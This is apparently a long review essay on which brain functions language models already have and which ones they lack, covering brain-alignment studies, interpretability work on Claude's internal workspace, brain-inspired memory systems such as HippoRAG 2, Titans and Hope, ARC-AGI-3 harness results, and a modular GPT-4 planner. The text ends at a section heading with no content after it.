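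H.M.'s injury also affected several parts of his brain. The operation destroyed almost all of his amygdala but left part of the back half of his hippocampus, and later scans showed damage to his cerebellum, probably from epilepsy medicine. *Memory, modelling and Marr* notes that the first attempts to reproduce his amnesia in monkeys and rats largely failed. Damage outside the hippocampus can also cause amnesia. *Looking beyond the hippocampus* explains that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, an amnesia that often follows alcoholism, have shrunken mamillary bodies, small structures that receive signals from the hippocampus. An engineer who copied only the hippocampus might therefore leave out much of the memory circuit, and a functional equivalent would need to reproduce what the whole circuit does.

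### Growing up without a cerebellum

People born without a cerebellum, which normally holds about 80% of the brain's neurons, are a closer comparison to an AI system that never had a part. In every well-studied case, the person had movement problems, such as late walking and slurred speech, and cognitive ones, such as delayed language and poor results at school. Popular accounts sometimes claim that these people live normally, which *Small but Mighty* calls a "neuromyth".

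They did learn to walk and speak, though, which suggests that the cerebellum mainly improves many abilities rather than making any of them possible. If so, an AI system that gained a counterpart to the cerebellum might become faster and more accurate at many tasks without passing the threshold test on any of them.

The evidence for this is limited. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* explains that many people with cerebellar agenesis die early, that data on the living are few and inconsistent, and that most have remnants of cerebellar tissue. The people researchers can study are therefore likely to have less severe cases. The person described in that paper also had an abnormally folded cortex, which could also have caused any difficulties they had.

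*Cerebellar Contributions to Cerebral Connectivity in Severe Mental Illness* treats early disruption of the cerebellum as the start of a cascade that affects connections elsewhere in the brain. If the cerebellum helps shape the cortex during childhood, adding a counterpart to an already trained language model would miss much of its benefit. Developers might have to train the two together from the beginning.

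### Reasoning without language

People with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, are roughly the reverse of a language model, because they have lost much of the part of the brain that handles words but still have the other parts. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes two such people, S.A. and P.R., whose strokes had destroyed most of the language areas on the left side of the brain. Neither could name any pictures aloud. In writing, S.A. named 24 of 60 and P.R. named 2. Yet both could understand events shown in pictures. *Recursive Subsystems in Aphasia and Alzheimer's Disease* reports that people with Broca's aphasia, who struggle to produce sentences, could answer questions about what characters in pictures were thinking.

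*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* disputes how much such cases show. It reports that people with the most severe loss of language, who cannot even match single words to pictures, also reason poorly. Those who mainly have trouble with grammar do relatively well, perhaps because they can still talk to themselves silently. S.A. and P.R. did well at matching words to pictures, so on this view they had kept the part of language that matters most for reasoning. But damage severe enough to destroy a person's knowledge of word meanings may also reach neighbouring areas that have other functions.

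Language also involves brain areas beyond those that these strokes destroyed. In July 2026, MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported that researchers had analysed scans of 772 people and found 17 further regions that respond to language, including parts of the cerebellum and hippocampus. Researchers do not yet know what these regions contribute, but a person with severe aphasia may retain some of them.

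Reasoning may be largely separate from language in adults, but S.A. and P.R. learned to reason while growing up with language. Their cases do not show that a child who never had language would reason equally well, and they are even weaker evidence about a system that starts with language alone. Language models already solve mathematical problems that take many steps, so training on text must produce at least some of the reasoning ability that people keep after losing most of their words. An engineer who added a separate reasoning module because the brain seems to have one might duplicate what the model already does.

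## Whether language models already do what the missing parts do

A brain-like component adds the most when the model does not already perform its function. Researchers check whether it does by comparing the model's internal activity with recordings from people's brains, or by looking inside the model for a particular function and changing it to see what happens. The comparison with brains bears most directly on the idea that a language model is a simulated language cortex.

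### How closely the models match the brain's language areas

In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) measured how brain alignment changes as a model learns. They compared models with the language network, a set of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of meaningless words. They used the same contrast to pick out 128 artificial neurons in each model.

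The brain data came from people who had read or listened to text while scanners or electrodes recorded their brain activity. The researchers ran the same text through the models. They then used ridge regression to find the weights w that best turned the model's activity x into the recorded activity y:

minimise Σ(y − w·x)² + λ‖w‖²

The second term keeps the weights small so that the regression does not just fit noise. The researchers tested the result on stories or topics left out of the fitting, and calculated the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity. Because brain recordings are noisy, the researchers divided this correlation by a consistency score, which estimates how well other people's brain activity predicts a given person's. If the correlation were 0.2 and the consistency score 0.4, the alignment score would be 0.5.

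AlKhamissi and colleagues applied this to eight Pythia models, which are open language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. Pythia's developers had trained all eight on the same set of about 300 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. The researchers tested 34 copies of each model against five sets of brain recordings. Alignment hardly changed during the first 128 million tokens, then rose steeply and peaked at around 8 billion, less than 3% of the way through training. After that it levelled off or declined.

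Knowledge of grammar also levelled off, after around 4 billion tokens of training. World knowledge and social, physical and common-sense reasoning kept improving long after alignment had stopped rising. Early in training, the words that a model predicted poorly tended to be the words that a group of 180 people read slowly, but this relationship weakened as the models became better than people at predicting the next word.

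Larger models did not reliably match the brain's language network better, although the largest had nearly 500 times as many weights as the smallest. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the same number of units in every model, because a larger model's extra units would give a regression more chances to fit the recordings.

A language model therefore resembles a simulated language cortex more closely early in training than when it is finished. The abilities that kept growing are ones that people with severe aphasia can often retain, so their counterparts in the brain, if they have any, probably lie outside the language network. A list of missing parts made by subtracting the language areas from a whole brain will include some functions that the model already has. The Pythia models are small and had no reward training, so today's reasoning models probably have more abilities that the language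 network lacks.

Researchers have begun to compare models with other brain systems. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) points to the multiple-demand network, which is active during mathematics, inductive reasoning and unfamiliar problems. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) reports moderate alignment with the default mode network, a group of regions involved in imagination and daydreaming, while people thought of new uses for objects. In that study, larger models matched the brain better (r = 0.55). The network and task were different, so this does not contradict the finding that size does not matter for the language network, but it does show that the finding is not a general rule.

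### Why a match can mislead

Two things can predict each other without working alike. Ice-cream sales predict the number of people at the beach because both depend on the weather. A language model might likewise predict brain activity only because the model and the brain both respond to the meanings of the same words.

AlKhamissi and colleagues found evidence of this problem. Untrained models with random weights still reached about half the alignment of trained ones. Most of that came from combining words across a passage. Even a plain average of the word representations did better than a network that used only the last word. The way researchers divide their data also matters, as Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues had argued in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024). If sentences from one topic appear in both the fitting data and the test data, the regression can exploit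 what they share. When AlKhamissi and colleagues put each topic in only one of the two sets for one dataset, the trained models' raw scores fell by half.

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) tested explanations for the match between language models and brain activity, using recordings of people who listened to stories in Mandarin, English or French. Models predicted brain activity in all three languages, including below the cortex. If the match arose because brains and models both predict the next word or both compress information, measures of prediction or compression should have risen and fallen across a model's layers as alignment did, but neither did. The paper concludes that alignment is robust but "less informative about shared computational mechanisms" than researchers had thought.

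*What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026) reports that three language models, including Gemma-2 and GPT-OSS, predicted activity in the primary auditory cortex while people listened in conversation. Gemma-2 and GPT-OSS process text, not sound. The simplest explanation is that the sounds people heard varied with the words, so the result doesn't show that these models contain an auditory cortex. A model can likewise predict activity in structures below the cortex without containing counterparts of them.

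*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained models to predict brain activity badly while keeping their ability to model the same text. These models did worse on language tests, especially of meaning and syntax, than similar models that had kept their alignment with the brain. This suggests that the alignment is more than a coincidence, and that whatever produces it also seems to help a model with language. But the training may have damaged information about meaning and syntax that brains and models both need, and the two could still process that information differently.

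To find out whether a model has a functional equivalent of a brain part, researchers need to identify the function inside the model and interfere with it.

### Gates that a small transformer learned

Working memory needs a way to choose what to keep. In a standard account of the brain, separate clusters of neurons in the prefrontal cortex hold different items, and the basal ganglia and thalamus control the gates to them. An input gate determines whether a new item enters a cluster, and an output gate determines which cluster influences the next response. Transformers have no such gates built in, but a 2024 experiment showed that a small transformer can learn them.

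In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory Tasks*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) gave a transformer a task with two memory slots. At each step, the model received a slot, a symbol and an instruction to store or ignore the symbol. It had to answer whether the slot already held that symbol. For example, if slot A holds a 5 and the next step presents a 3 for slot A, the right answer is "different". Slot A then holds a 3 if the instruction was "store", or still holds a 5 if it was "ignore". The best shortcut the researchers tried got 80% of answers right.

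Their model had only two layers, each with two attention heads (separate attention operations), and it answered every test question correctly. In its second layer, steps marked "store" received 86.8% of the attention and steps marked "ignore" received 0.4%. To test whether this pattern caused the answers, the researchers replaced the key of a stored step with the key that "ignore" would have produced, and left the rest of the network's activity unchanged. Attention shifted away from that step in every case. When they changed the slot in the query instead, the model always read the contents of the other slot. The keys therefore worked as input gates and the queries as output gates.

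Traylor and colleagues then trained 20 more models from different random starting weights. Five answered everything correctly, and the others scored between 94% and 99.99%. The perfect models generally did better on the gating tests, while some of the others scored as low as 49%, so a model can do fairly well without learning proper gates. In many runs, the gates appeared suddenly as error fell steeply. Ordinary training can evidently produce a new function abruptly, without any new part being added.

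This is strong causal evidence that attention can learn to gate, but it comes from a tiny network trained on six million examples of one task. It does not show that a large language model gates in the same way. The researchers did not test longer sequences or unfamiliar symbols, and they note that similar transformers had struggled to generalise on a simpler memory task. The transformer also keeps every earlier step available, whereas a person loses any item they don't hold in memory. The experiment tested only the gates, not the basal ganglia's continuing learning from dopamine.

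### Attention and the hippocampus

The link between transformers and the hippocampus goes back to a mathematical result from 2021. Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, started from the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, an existing model of the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. It has a code g for the animal's location and a code x for what the animal perceives there, and its memory binds the two together. When the animal returns to a place, the model compares the current location with every earlier one and recalls what it perceived at the most similar ones. After some simplification, the two kinds of recall look like this:

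hippocampal model: recalled x = α Σ (g · gₜ) xₜ

transformer: recalled x = Σ softmax(g · gₜ / √d) xₜ

Here gₜ and xₜ are the location and perception at an earlier time t, α is a constant, and d is the length of the location code. Both formulas add up past perceptions, weighted by how closely each past location matches the present one. The current location is the query, past locations are the keys and past perceptions are the values. The main difference is that softmax gives most of the weight to the best matches.

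Whittington and colleagues then built a transformer along these lines, changing an ordinary one in three ways. Its queries and keys used only position, and its values used only perceptions. It could use only information from the past. It also learned to update its position code after each movement, whereas ordinary transformers of the time typically used a fixed code for each place in the sequence. They trained it to predict what it would encounter next on a grid. After encountering a cat and then moving north, east, south and west, it should predict the cat again, even if it had never taken that last step before.

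The learned position codes came to resemble grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at regularly spaced locations. Some of the units used for recall resembled place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire at particular places. Whittington and colleagues warn that the derivation, not the resemblance to these cells, is the reason to think the systems are related. They did not disable the grid-like units to test whether the transformer needed them for navigation.

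An ordinary language model lacks the learned updating of position that produced the grid-like codes. The correspondence is also with a theory of the hippocampus, and that theory could be wrong. Even if it is right, Whittington and colleagues point out that people with severe hippocampal damage can still talk and understand speech, so areas of the cortex may perform something like attention too. That weakens Seol's case for matching the transformer to the hippocampus in particular, though Seol describes the match as functional and not anatomical.

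A language model can clearly recall material within its context. When part of an earlier passage reappears, attention can retrieve the rest, much as a smell can bring back a memory. But the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine also stores each new experience by changing its connections, which a released language model doesn't do. A long context holds far more than H.M. could keep in mind, but its contents are also lost when the session ends unless something else saves them.

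### A shared workspace inside Claude

The most detailed evidence comes from full-sized language models. Global workspace theory holds that the brain's many specialised processes work separately, but that a small amount of selected information becomes available to all of them at once. A person can then describe this information, reason with it or use it to plan. Neuroscientists use the theory to explain conscious access, but they can test for such a workspace without deciding whether a system has experiences.

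Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a workspace mainly in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change in its activity h would alter the final layer at the same or a later token, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

They used this to derive a direction for each token in the vocabulary, a pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to output that token, immediately or later. They call the space formed by small combinations of these directions the J-space. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activity at any layer.

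The researchers built this tool to find what the model could put into words, but the same patterns also carry unspoken steps of reasoning. When Claude had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" became active, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the model's activity along the "spider" and "ant" directions and changed nothing else, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps of this kind produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

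A workspace should also let different processes use the same information. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the concept of France for China inside the model, its answers about the country's capital, language and continent all changed to fit China. The swap was less consistent across a wider set of countries, months, animals and numbers, working in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. It mostly failed where the original concept had been only weakly active.

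The researchers also checked whether the J-space mattered more than the rest of the activity that represents a concept. For 90 two-step questions, they located the unspoken concept by another method and split its pattern into a small part inside the J-space and a much larger remainder. Swapping the small part changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. The latter figure fell to 6% when they stopped the swap from affecting the J-space further on.

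Routine processing mostly bypasses this workspace. When the researchers swapped Spanish for French in the workspace, Claude said that a Spanish passage was in French but kept writing in Spanish. When they suppressed the most active J-space directions across many layers, the model could still classify text and extract answers from a passage, but its accuracy on multi-step questions fell almost to zero. Its performance on mathematics fell less when it could write out its working, probably because the text then held the intermediate results. These results matter for the proposal to add a reasoning module because training had already produced a mechanism for holding a thought and using it in several ways. This mechanism was present even before reward training.

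Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, accept many of the parallels. They helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, in which long-range neurons spread information between distant areas of cortex. Their main reservation about the evidence concerns ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing activity in the brain when information enters the workspace. Later experiments by Gurnee and colleagues partly addressed this. When they blended the input for two countries in varying proportions, activity in the early layers changed gradually with the blend, but activity from a little over a third of the way through the network switched sharply to one country or the other. It is still unclear whether the model's workspace is as limited as a person's. About 25 directions can be active at once, but many overlap in meaning, and Dehaene and Naccache report an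 estimate of about six separate ideas across the layers.

The mechanism also differs from the brain's, in which loops between areas can sustain a thought indefinitely. A transformer passes activity forward through a fixed number of layers, though those layers can still carry out steps in order. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 became prominent at successively later layers. A model can extend such a calculation by writing notes, but these carry much less information than a loop inside a brain.

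Anthropic was studying its own models, and Dehaene and Naccache wrote their commentary after several rounds of discussion with the team, some of which led to new experiments. Outside researchers can try the method on open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* tries to reproduce a small example on one. The method finds only concepts that a single token can name, and the researchers can't make sense of some of its readings. But the interventions changed behaviour in ways the researchers had predicted, which is much better evidence than a resemblance to brain activity.

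### Which functions are present, partial or absent

"Good" evidence in this table means the function follows from how the network operates or that tests on full-sized language models show it clearly.

| Function | Brain parts most often linked to it | Evidence of an equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Processing grammar | Language network | Good |
| Holding an intermediate result and using it in several ways | Prefrontal and other association cortex | Good |
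| Recalling an earlier item from a cue | Hippocampus | Good, but only within the context |
| Storing some items and ignoring others | Prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia | Partial |
| Suppressing an obvious response | Prefrontal cortex | Partial |
| Changing a choice after a good or bad outcome | Basal ganglia | Partial, and only within the context |
| Keeping a map-like code for position | Hippocampus and entorhinal cortex | Partial |
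| Storing events permanently | Hippocampus | Absent while weights stay fixed |
| Absorbing new experience into general knowledge | Hippocampus and cortex | Absent while weights stay fixed |
| Forming lasting habits from reward | Basal ganglia | Absent while weights stay fixed |

The evidence for suppression comes from a test in which Claude read about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, then had to name either the country or a different one. Removing the direction for France in the early part of the workspace hardly affected how well Claude could name France, but it made Claude fail to avoid the name about five times as often. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to the way the prefrontal cortex holds back an automatic response. The test covers only one kind of task, though, and provides little evidence about whether a model can resist distraction over a day's work.

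Gurnee and colleagues also tested a simple reward-based choice. Claude saw a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, along with a statement that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. Its J-space then contained words such as "repeat" or "switch", and when the researchers swapped these words, its choice changed. A model can therefore use the result of one action to choose the next. But the researchers had described the outcome in words and told the model to consider repeating or switching, so the experiment does not show that a model can generate its own rewards. None of these studies looked for a counterpart of the cerebellum or the hypothalamus.

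The missing functions all need something to persist after the session ends, so a larger model or a longer context does not provide them. Dehaene and Naccache likewise say that Claude lacks episodic memory because a conversation does not change its long-term connections.

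## What happened when memory systems were added

Released language models cannot store events permanently, so adding memory is a good test of whether a brain-like component changes what a system can do. Researchers have built several such components from theories of how brains remember. Engineers have also given models more memory without using neuroscience, so the two approaches can be compared.

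### Why a brain would need two learners

James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed complementary learning systems theory in 1995 to explain why the brain has both a hippocampus that quickly stores single events and a cortex that learns slowly. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus replays recent events, so the cortex can learn them gradually, mixed in with older material.

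Mixing old examples with new ones can keep a network from losing what it has learned. Suppose a network predicts whether an animal can fly by adding up one weight for each of its features. The weight for "bird" is 1 and the weight for "penguin" is 0, so the network correctly predicts 1 for a robin. It then has to learn to predict 0 for a penguin. If it trains only on penguins, every correction lowers both weights equally, because a penguin has both features. The weights end at 0.5 and −0.5, so the prediction for a penguin is now 0, but the prediction for a robin has dropped from 1 to 0.5. If the network alternates penguins with robins, which requires that the robin examples were stored, the weights settle at 1 and −1 and both predictions are correct.

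Rao and colleagues say the brain may also replay new combinations of fragments from different events, which would let the cortex practice for situations that never occurred. They propose that a language model write surprising episodes to a separate memory and train on recombined episodes in an offline "sleep" phase.

### A search index modelled on the hippocampus

Many AI products get new facts through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and pastes the most relevant passages into the model's context. The search usually looks for passages close in meaning to the question, so it can miss an answer that requires linking two documents. *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) presents HippoRAG 2, a system designed to fix this. The language model serves as the analogue of the cortex, and a graph of linked facts serves as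 the analogue of the hippocampus.

To build the graph, a language model breaks each passage into short statements, such as "Erik Hort, born in, Montebello". The system links phrases that occur in the same statement or mean nearly the same thing, and links every passage to its phrases. When a question arrives, the system finds the statements closest to it in meaning, and a language model discards the irrelevant ones. The search then spreads through the graph from the remaining phrases, using a version of the PageRank algorithm:

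r = (1 − d)s + dMr

Here s holds the starting weights, which are largest for the chosen phrases and small for every passage. M passes each node's score to its neighbours, d sets how far the scores spread, and r holds the final scores. The highest-scoring passages go into the context.

One test question asked for the county of Erik Hort's birthplace. A standard search returned the article on Hort, then one on Horton Park in Minnesota and one on Hertfordshire. HippoRAG 2 also returned the article on Montebello, New York, which the model needed to answer the question.

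Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues gave the retrieved passages to Llama-3.3-70B and scored how far the words in its answers overlapped with the correct ones.

| Retrieval method | Average answer score |
|---|---|
| None | 38.4 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 47.7 |
| Original HippoRAG | 53.1 |
| Search by meaning (NV-Embed-v2) | 57.0 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 59.8 |

Ordinary search by meaning improved the score by 18.6 points, and the hippocampal design added another 2.8. The first HippoRAG did worse than ordinary search. The paper's headline gain of 7 points matches a different measure, the share of needed passages that appear in the first five results. On questions that require several documents, this share rose from 80% to 87%, but answer scores rose by only about 4 points, and most of that increase came from one of the four question sets.

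In the ablations, the same share of passages fell from 87.1% to 81.0% when the graph contained no passages, and to 74.6% when the system matched names in the question instead of whole statements. Removing the filter, which the designers modelled on human recognition memory, lowered it by only 0.7 points. Much of the benefit therefore came from how the system linked a question to the graph, which is a familiar problem in search engineering.

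The largest collection had 22,849 passages, which is small for a company archive. HippoRAG 2 also implements only the fast half of complementary learning. It can store a new document immediately, but the language model that serves as the cortex never learns from the graph's contents.

### A memory that changes while the model reads

Titans, a design from Google Research, puts the memory inside the network. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, add a small network, M, whose weights keep changing while the model is in use. As in attention, the model turns each token into a key k and a value v. It then checks how well M can already produce the value from the key:

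ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

The gradient of this error, ∇ℓ, shows how M's weights should change to reduce it. Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "surprise", because a large one means that the input differs from what M has stored, and people also tend to remember events that violate their expectations. The model updates M in two steps:

Sₜ = ηSₜ₋₁ − θ∇ℓ

Mₜ = (1 − α)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

The first line carries some earlier surprise forward, so M also stores what follows a surprising event. In the second line, α controls forgetting. The model learns during training how to set η, θ and α for each token. To recall something, it passes a query through M without changing M's weights.

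Behrouz and colleagues tried three ways of combining the memory module with attention. The module can supply recalled material to attention as extra context, control how much of attention's output passes through, or form a layer before attention. Supplying extra context worked best on long texts.

Their largest models had 760 million weights and trained on 30 billion tokens. The best versions averaged 52.5% on tests of language and common-sense reasoning, compared with 48.6% for a transformer and 51.4% for the best rival that combined attention with another kind of memory. In the ablations, the memory network alone scored 47.8% on reasoning. Its score fell to 45.1% without forgetting and to 45.5% without carried-over surprise, both ideas from psychology. Removing a convolution, a standard engineering component unrelated to the theory of memory, had nearly as large an effect, lowering the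 score to 45.8%.

Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, rebuilt Titans because Google had not released its code. In a film-recommendation task, the memory raised a ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, but a standard model reached 0.45. They then trained only the memory on new text, with the rest of an already trained network frozen. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place.

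These models were small and read text in chunks of at most 128 tokens, so the experiment does not show what a large Titans model could do. It does suggest that adding a memory to an already trained model can be difficult. Di Nepi and colleagues think that the frozen network may have kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory. H.M.'s brain, by contrast, had developed alongside its hippocampus.

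### Memories that change at different speeds

Titans loses what it learns in this way when the context ends, as Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Nested Learning*. They attribute this to transformers having parts that change at only two speeds. Attention takes in every new token, while the feed-forward layers, which hold most of what the model learned in training, never change afterwards.

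Their model, Hope, adds speeds in between. It passes information through a chain of small networks, and network i adds up its corrections and applies them only once every Cᵢ tokens:

new weights = old weights − sum of corrections from the last Cᵢ tokens

A network that changes often adapts quickly but soon overwrites what it had learned. One that changes less often may still hold the lost knowledge, and the design lets it pass some back. Hope also includes a modified Titans memory that learns to adjust its own keys, values and learning rates.

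Hope has no artificial hippocampus. Behrouz and colleagues argue that memory is spread throughout the brain, and cite children who went on to live largely normal lives after surgeons removed or disconnected half of the brain. These cases show how flexible a young brain is, but H.M. never recovered from losing much less tissue. Hope also imitates only the process that stabilises a memory soon after an event. It leaves out the later replay during sleep, though Behrouz and colleagues accept that this may matter just as much.

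To test continual learning, the researchers adapted Llama 3 models with about 3 billion and 8 billion weights so that their feed-forward layers changed at several speeds, then trained them on another 15 billion tokens. In one experiment, a model had to learn Manchu and Kalamang from material in its context and then translate both into English. An ordinary model could handle either language alone, but its scores collapsed when it learned one after the other. Hope with three extra levels of memory almost matched the ordinary model's single-language scores, and versions with fewer levels did worse. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to the problem that complementary learning systems theory describes.

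The different speeds mattered less on standard tests, which is not surprising, since those tests require the model to remember little from one question to the next. In an ablation, removing the different speeds lowered the reasoning score from 58.1% to 57.3%, while preventing the model from adjusting its own values lowered it to 55.1%.

Compressing the past into weights also makes exact recall harder. When models had to find one item among many similar ones in a text of 16,000 tokens, a plain transformer succeeded 61% of the time, Hope 15% and a version of Titans without attention 8%. A version of Hope that kept full attention also reached 61%. Attention stores every token separately, so it is better at exact recall, at least until the text no longer fits in the context.

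### ARC-AGI-3 and the model's own earlier thoughts

The biggest gain from better memory came from changes to a harness, the software that runs around a model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, reports tests of that model on two harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that an AI must work out without instructions. The AI is scored by how few actions it needs compared with people.

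| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the Standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the visible notes it writes. Its notes were good, using a compact shorthand to record object positions, the game's rules and the next moves. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. When a conversation grows too long, this harness replaces older material with a shorter version, a process called compaction. Astra did better on the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" than on the Standard harness with maximum effort. The best run on the Provider Adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

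OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI did not publish separate scores for the two settings, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Both comparisons are fair because they keep the model the same. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a popular comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, in which both the model and the harness differ.

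Astra already had the skills to win these games and mainly needed to remember what it had worked out. This resembles the unblocking Herd expects, in which one weak function holds back several good ones. But saved text and summaries supplied the missing function, without a brain-like store or any change to the weights. The benchmark also doesn't show whether an artificial hippocampus would help elsewhere. The main purpose of a hippocampus would be to keep experience for days or months, and the harness only had to preserve thoughts within one attempt at a game. A score of 99.9% also leaves almost no room for a better memory to show an advantage.

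The experiment is also closer to restoring a missing part than to adding a new one. According to OpenAI, its models are trained with their earlier reasoning available, and ChatGPT and the programming agent Codex also keep it. A harness that discards this reasoning removes something the model has learned to rely on. Restoring it can therefore produce a large gain, even if adding an unfamiliar kind of memory to the same model would achieve little.

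### Thresholds and slopes

Some of these results pass the threshold test. At low reasoning effort, Astra's score rose from 17.5% to 98.0% when only the harness changed. Hope also scored 100% on an artificial task of tracking whether a string had an even number of letters, where a transformer scored 0%. But an LSTM, a type of network from 1997, scored 100% as well. LSTMs and Hope are both recurrent, meaning that they update an internal state as they read, and recurrence is a more likely explanation for Hope's score than anything specific to brain-like memory.

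For the slope test, Behrouz and colleagues trained Hope and a transformer at two sizes. The larger models had 1.3 billion weights and used nearly six times as much computing power as the smaller ones. The paper reports perplexity, whose logarithm is the average error in predicting the next token. The table shows how much lower Hope's error was than the transformer's.

| Test text | Hope's lead at 760 million weights | Hope's lead at 1.3 billion weights |
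|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| LAMBADA | 0.19 | 0.56 |

On Wikitext, which consists of encyclopedia articles, the lead shrank slightly, which would fit Hope lowering a in the scaling law without changing b. On LAMBADA, which tests the last word of passages from novels, the lead almost tripled, which would fit a higher b. Two model sizes are too few to show whether Hope changes b, especially when the results on the two tests differ. Training GPT-4 took roughly 25,000 times as much computing power as training the larger Hope model, so even a clear trend would have to continue far beyond the tested sizes to matter for the leading systems. Titans and HippoRAG 2 provide no better evidence of a change in slope.

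### How much lasting learning has reached products

To pass the learning test, a system must improve and keep the improvement. HippoRAG 2 partly passes, because a stored document remains available in later sessions. But it adds facts, whereas a worker who gets better at a job also gains skills and judgement. Hope's language experiment comes closer, because the model learned one new language and kept that skill while learning another. The researchers did not test whether the model would retain either language after weeks of other work.

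Products in late 2026 seem to rely mostly on stored text. In early 2025, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues described retrieval as the "de facto continual learning solution" for production systems. In July 2026, OpenAI also described retained reasoning and summaries, which help within a long conversation or task. Notes and skill files that agents keep between sessions can also improve later work.

Memories that change a network's weights during use are still mainly a research subject. *Decision Titan* (October 2026) tries the Titans approach in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from recorded behaviour instead of its own actions. *HERD*, with its transfer from harness to weights, is closer to what the 1995 theory describes. A company could be doing something similar privately, but there is no good public evidence that a widely used model learns from daily use this way.

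## What happened when planning, hierarchy and specialised modules were added

Researchers have tried to copy several brain functions besides memory. Some have added planning, which neuroscientists link mainly to the prefrontal cortex. Others have paired a slow network with a fast one, because some areas of cortex work on longer timescales than others. Two of these systems solved puzzles that many ordinary models of their time could not, and ablations of both show how much the brain-like parts contributed.

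### A planner built from copies of GPT-4

*Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023) starts from the observation that language models do not reliably use what they know when planning. When the models had to plan a route through a set of connected rooms, they often went through doors that did not exist, even though they could recognise such a step as impossible when asked about it separately.

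The researchers therefore divided planning among six modules in a system called the Modular Agentic Planner (MAP). Each module is a separate copy of GPT-4 with its own instructions and, in most tests, two or three worked examples.

| Module | Job | Brain area with a similar role |
|---|---|---|
| TaskDecomposer | Sets a subgoal | Anterior prefrontal cortex |
| Actor | Proposes moves | None named |
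| Monitor | Rejects moves that break the rules | Anterior cingulate cortex |
| Predictor | Works out the position after a move | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Evaluator | Estimates how many moves remain | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Orchestrator | Decides whether the goal has been reached | Anterior prefrontal cortex |

One test was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Mondal and colleagues replaced the disks and pegs with numbers in three lists, so that GPT-4 could not simply recall solutions from its training data. Only the last number in a list can move, and only to a list whose numbers are all smaller. If list A holds 0, 1 and 2 and the other lists are empty, moving all three numbers to list C takes at least seven moves.

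The TaskDecomposer first sets the subgoal of leaving 0 in list A and moving 1 and 2 to B, because 0 has to reach list C first and the other two numbers block it. The Actor then proposes two moves, 2 to B or 2 to C, since only 2 is free. If the Actor proposed moving 1 instead, the Monitor should reject the move and send back the reason.

The Predictor works out the result of each legal move, and the Actor proposes further moves from there, so the system looks two moves ahead. The subgoal takes one more move if 2 goes to C and 1 goes to B, but three more if 2 goes to B and 1 goes to C. An accurate Evaluator therefore rates moving 2 to C higher. The system adds that move to its plan and searches again. After three moves the Orchestrator should report that the subgoal is complete, and the final goal takes another four.

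The comparison with the brain is loose. Mondal and colleagues also drew on reinforcement learning, which has long had separate parts for choosing actions and judging states. They added the Monitor and the Orchestrator because language models break rules and need a way to tell when they have finished. The 2025 Nature Communications version, *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, emphasizes the comparison with the brain and presents the results as a benefit of using cognitive neuroscience.

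### What the planner gained and what it cost

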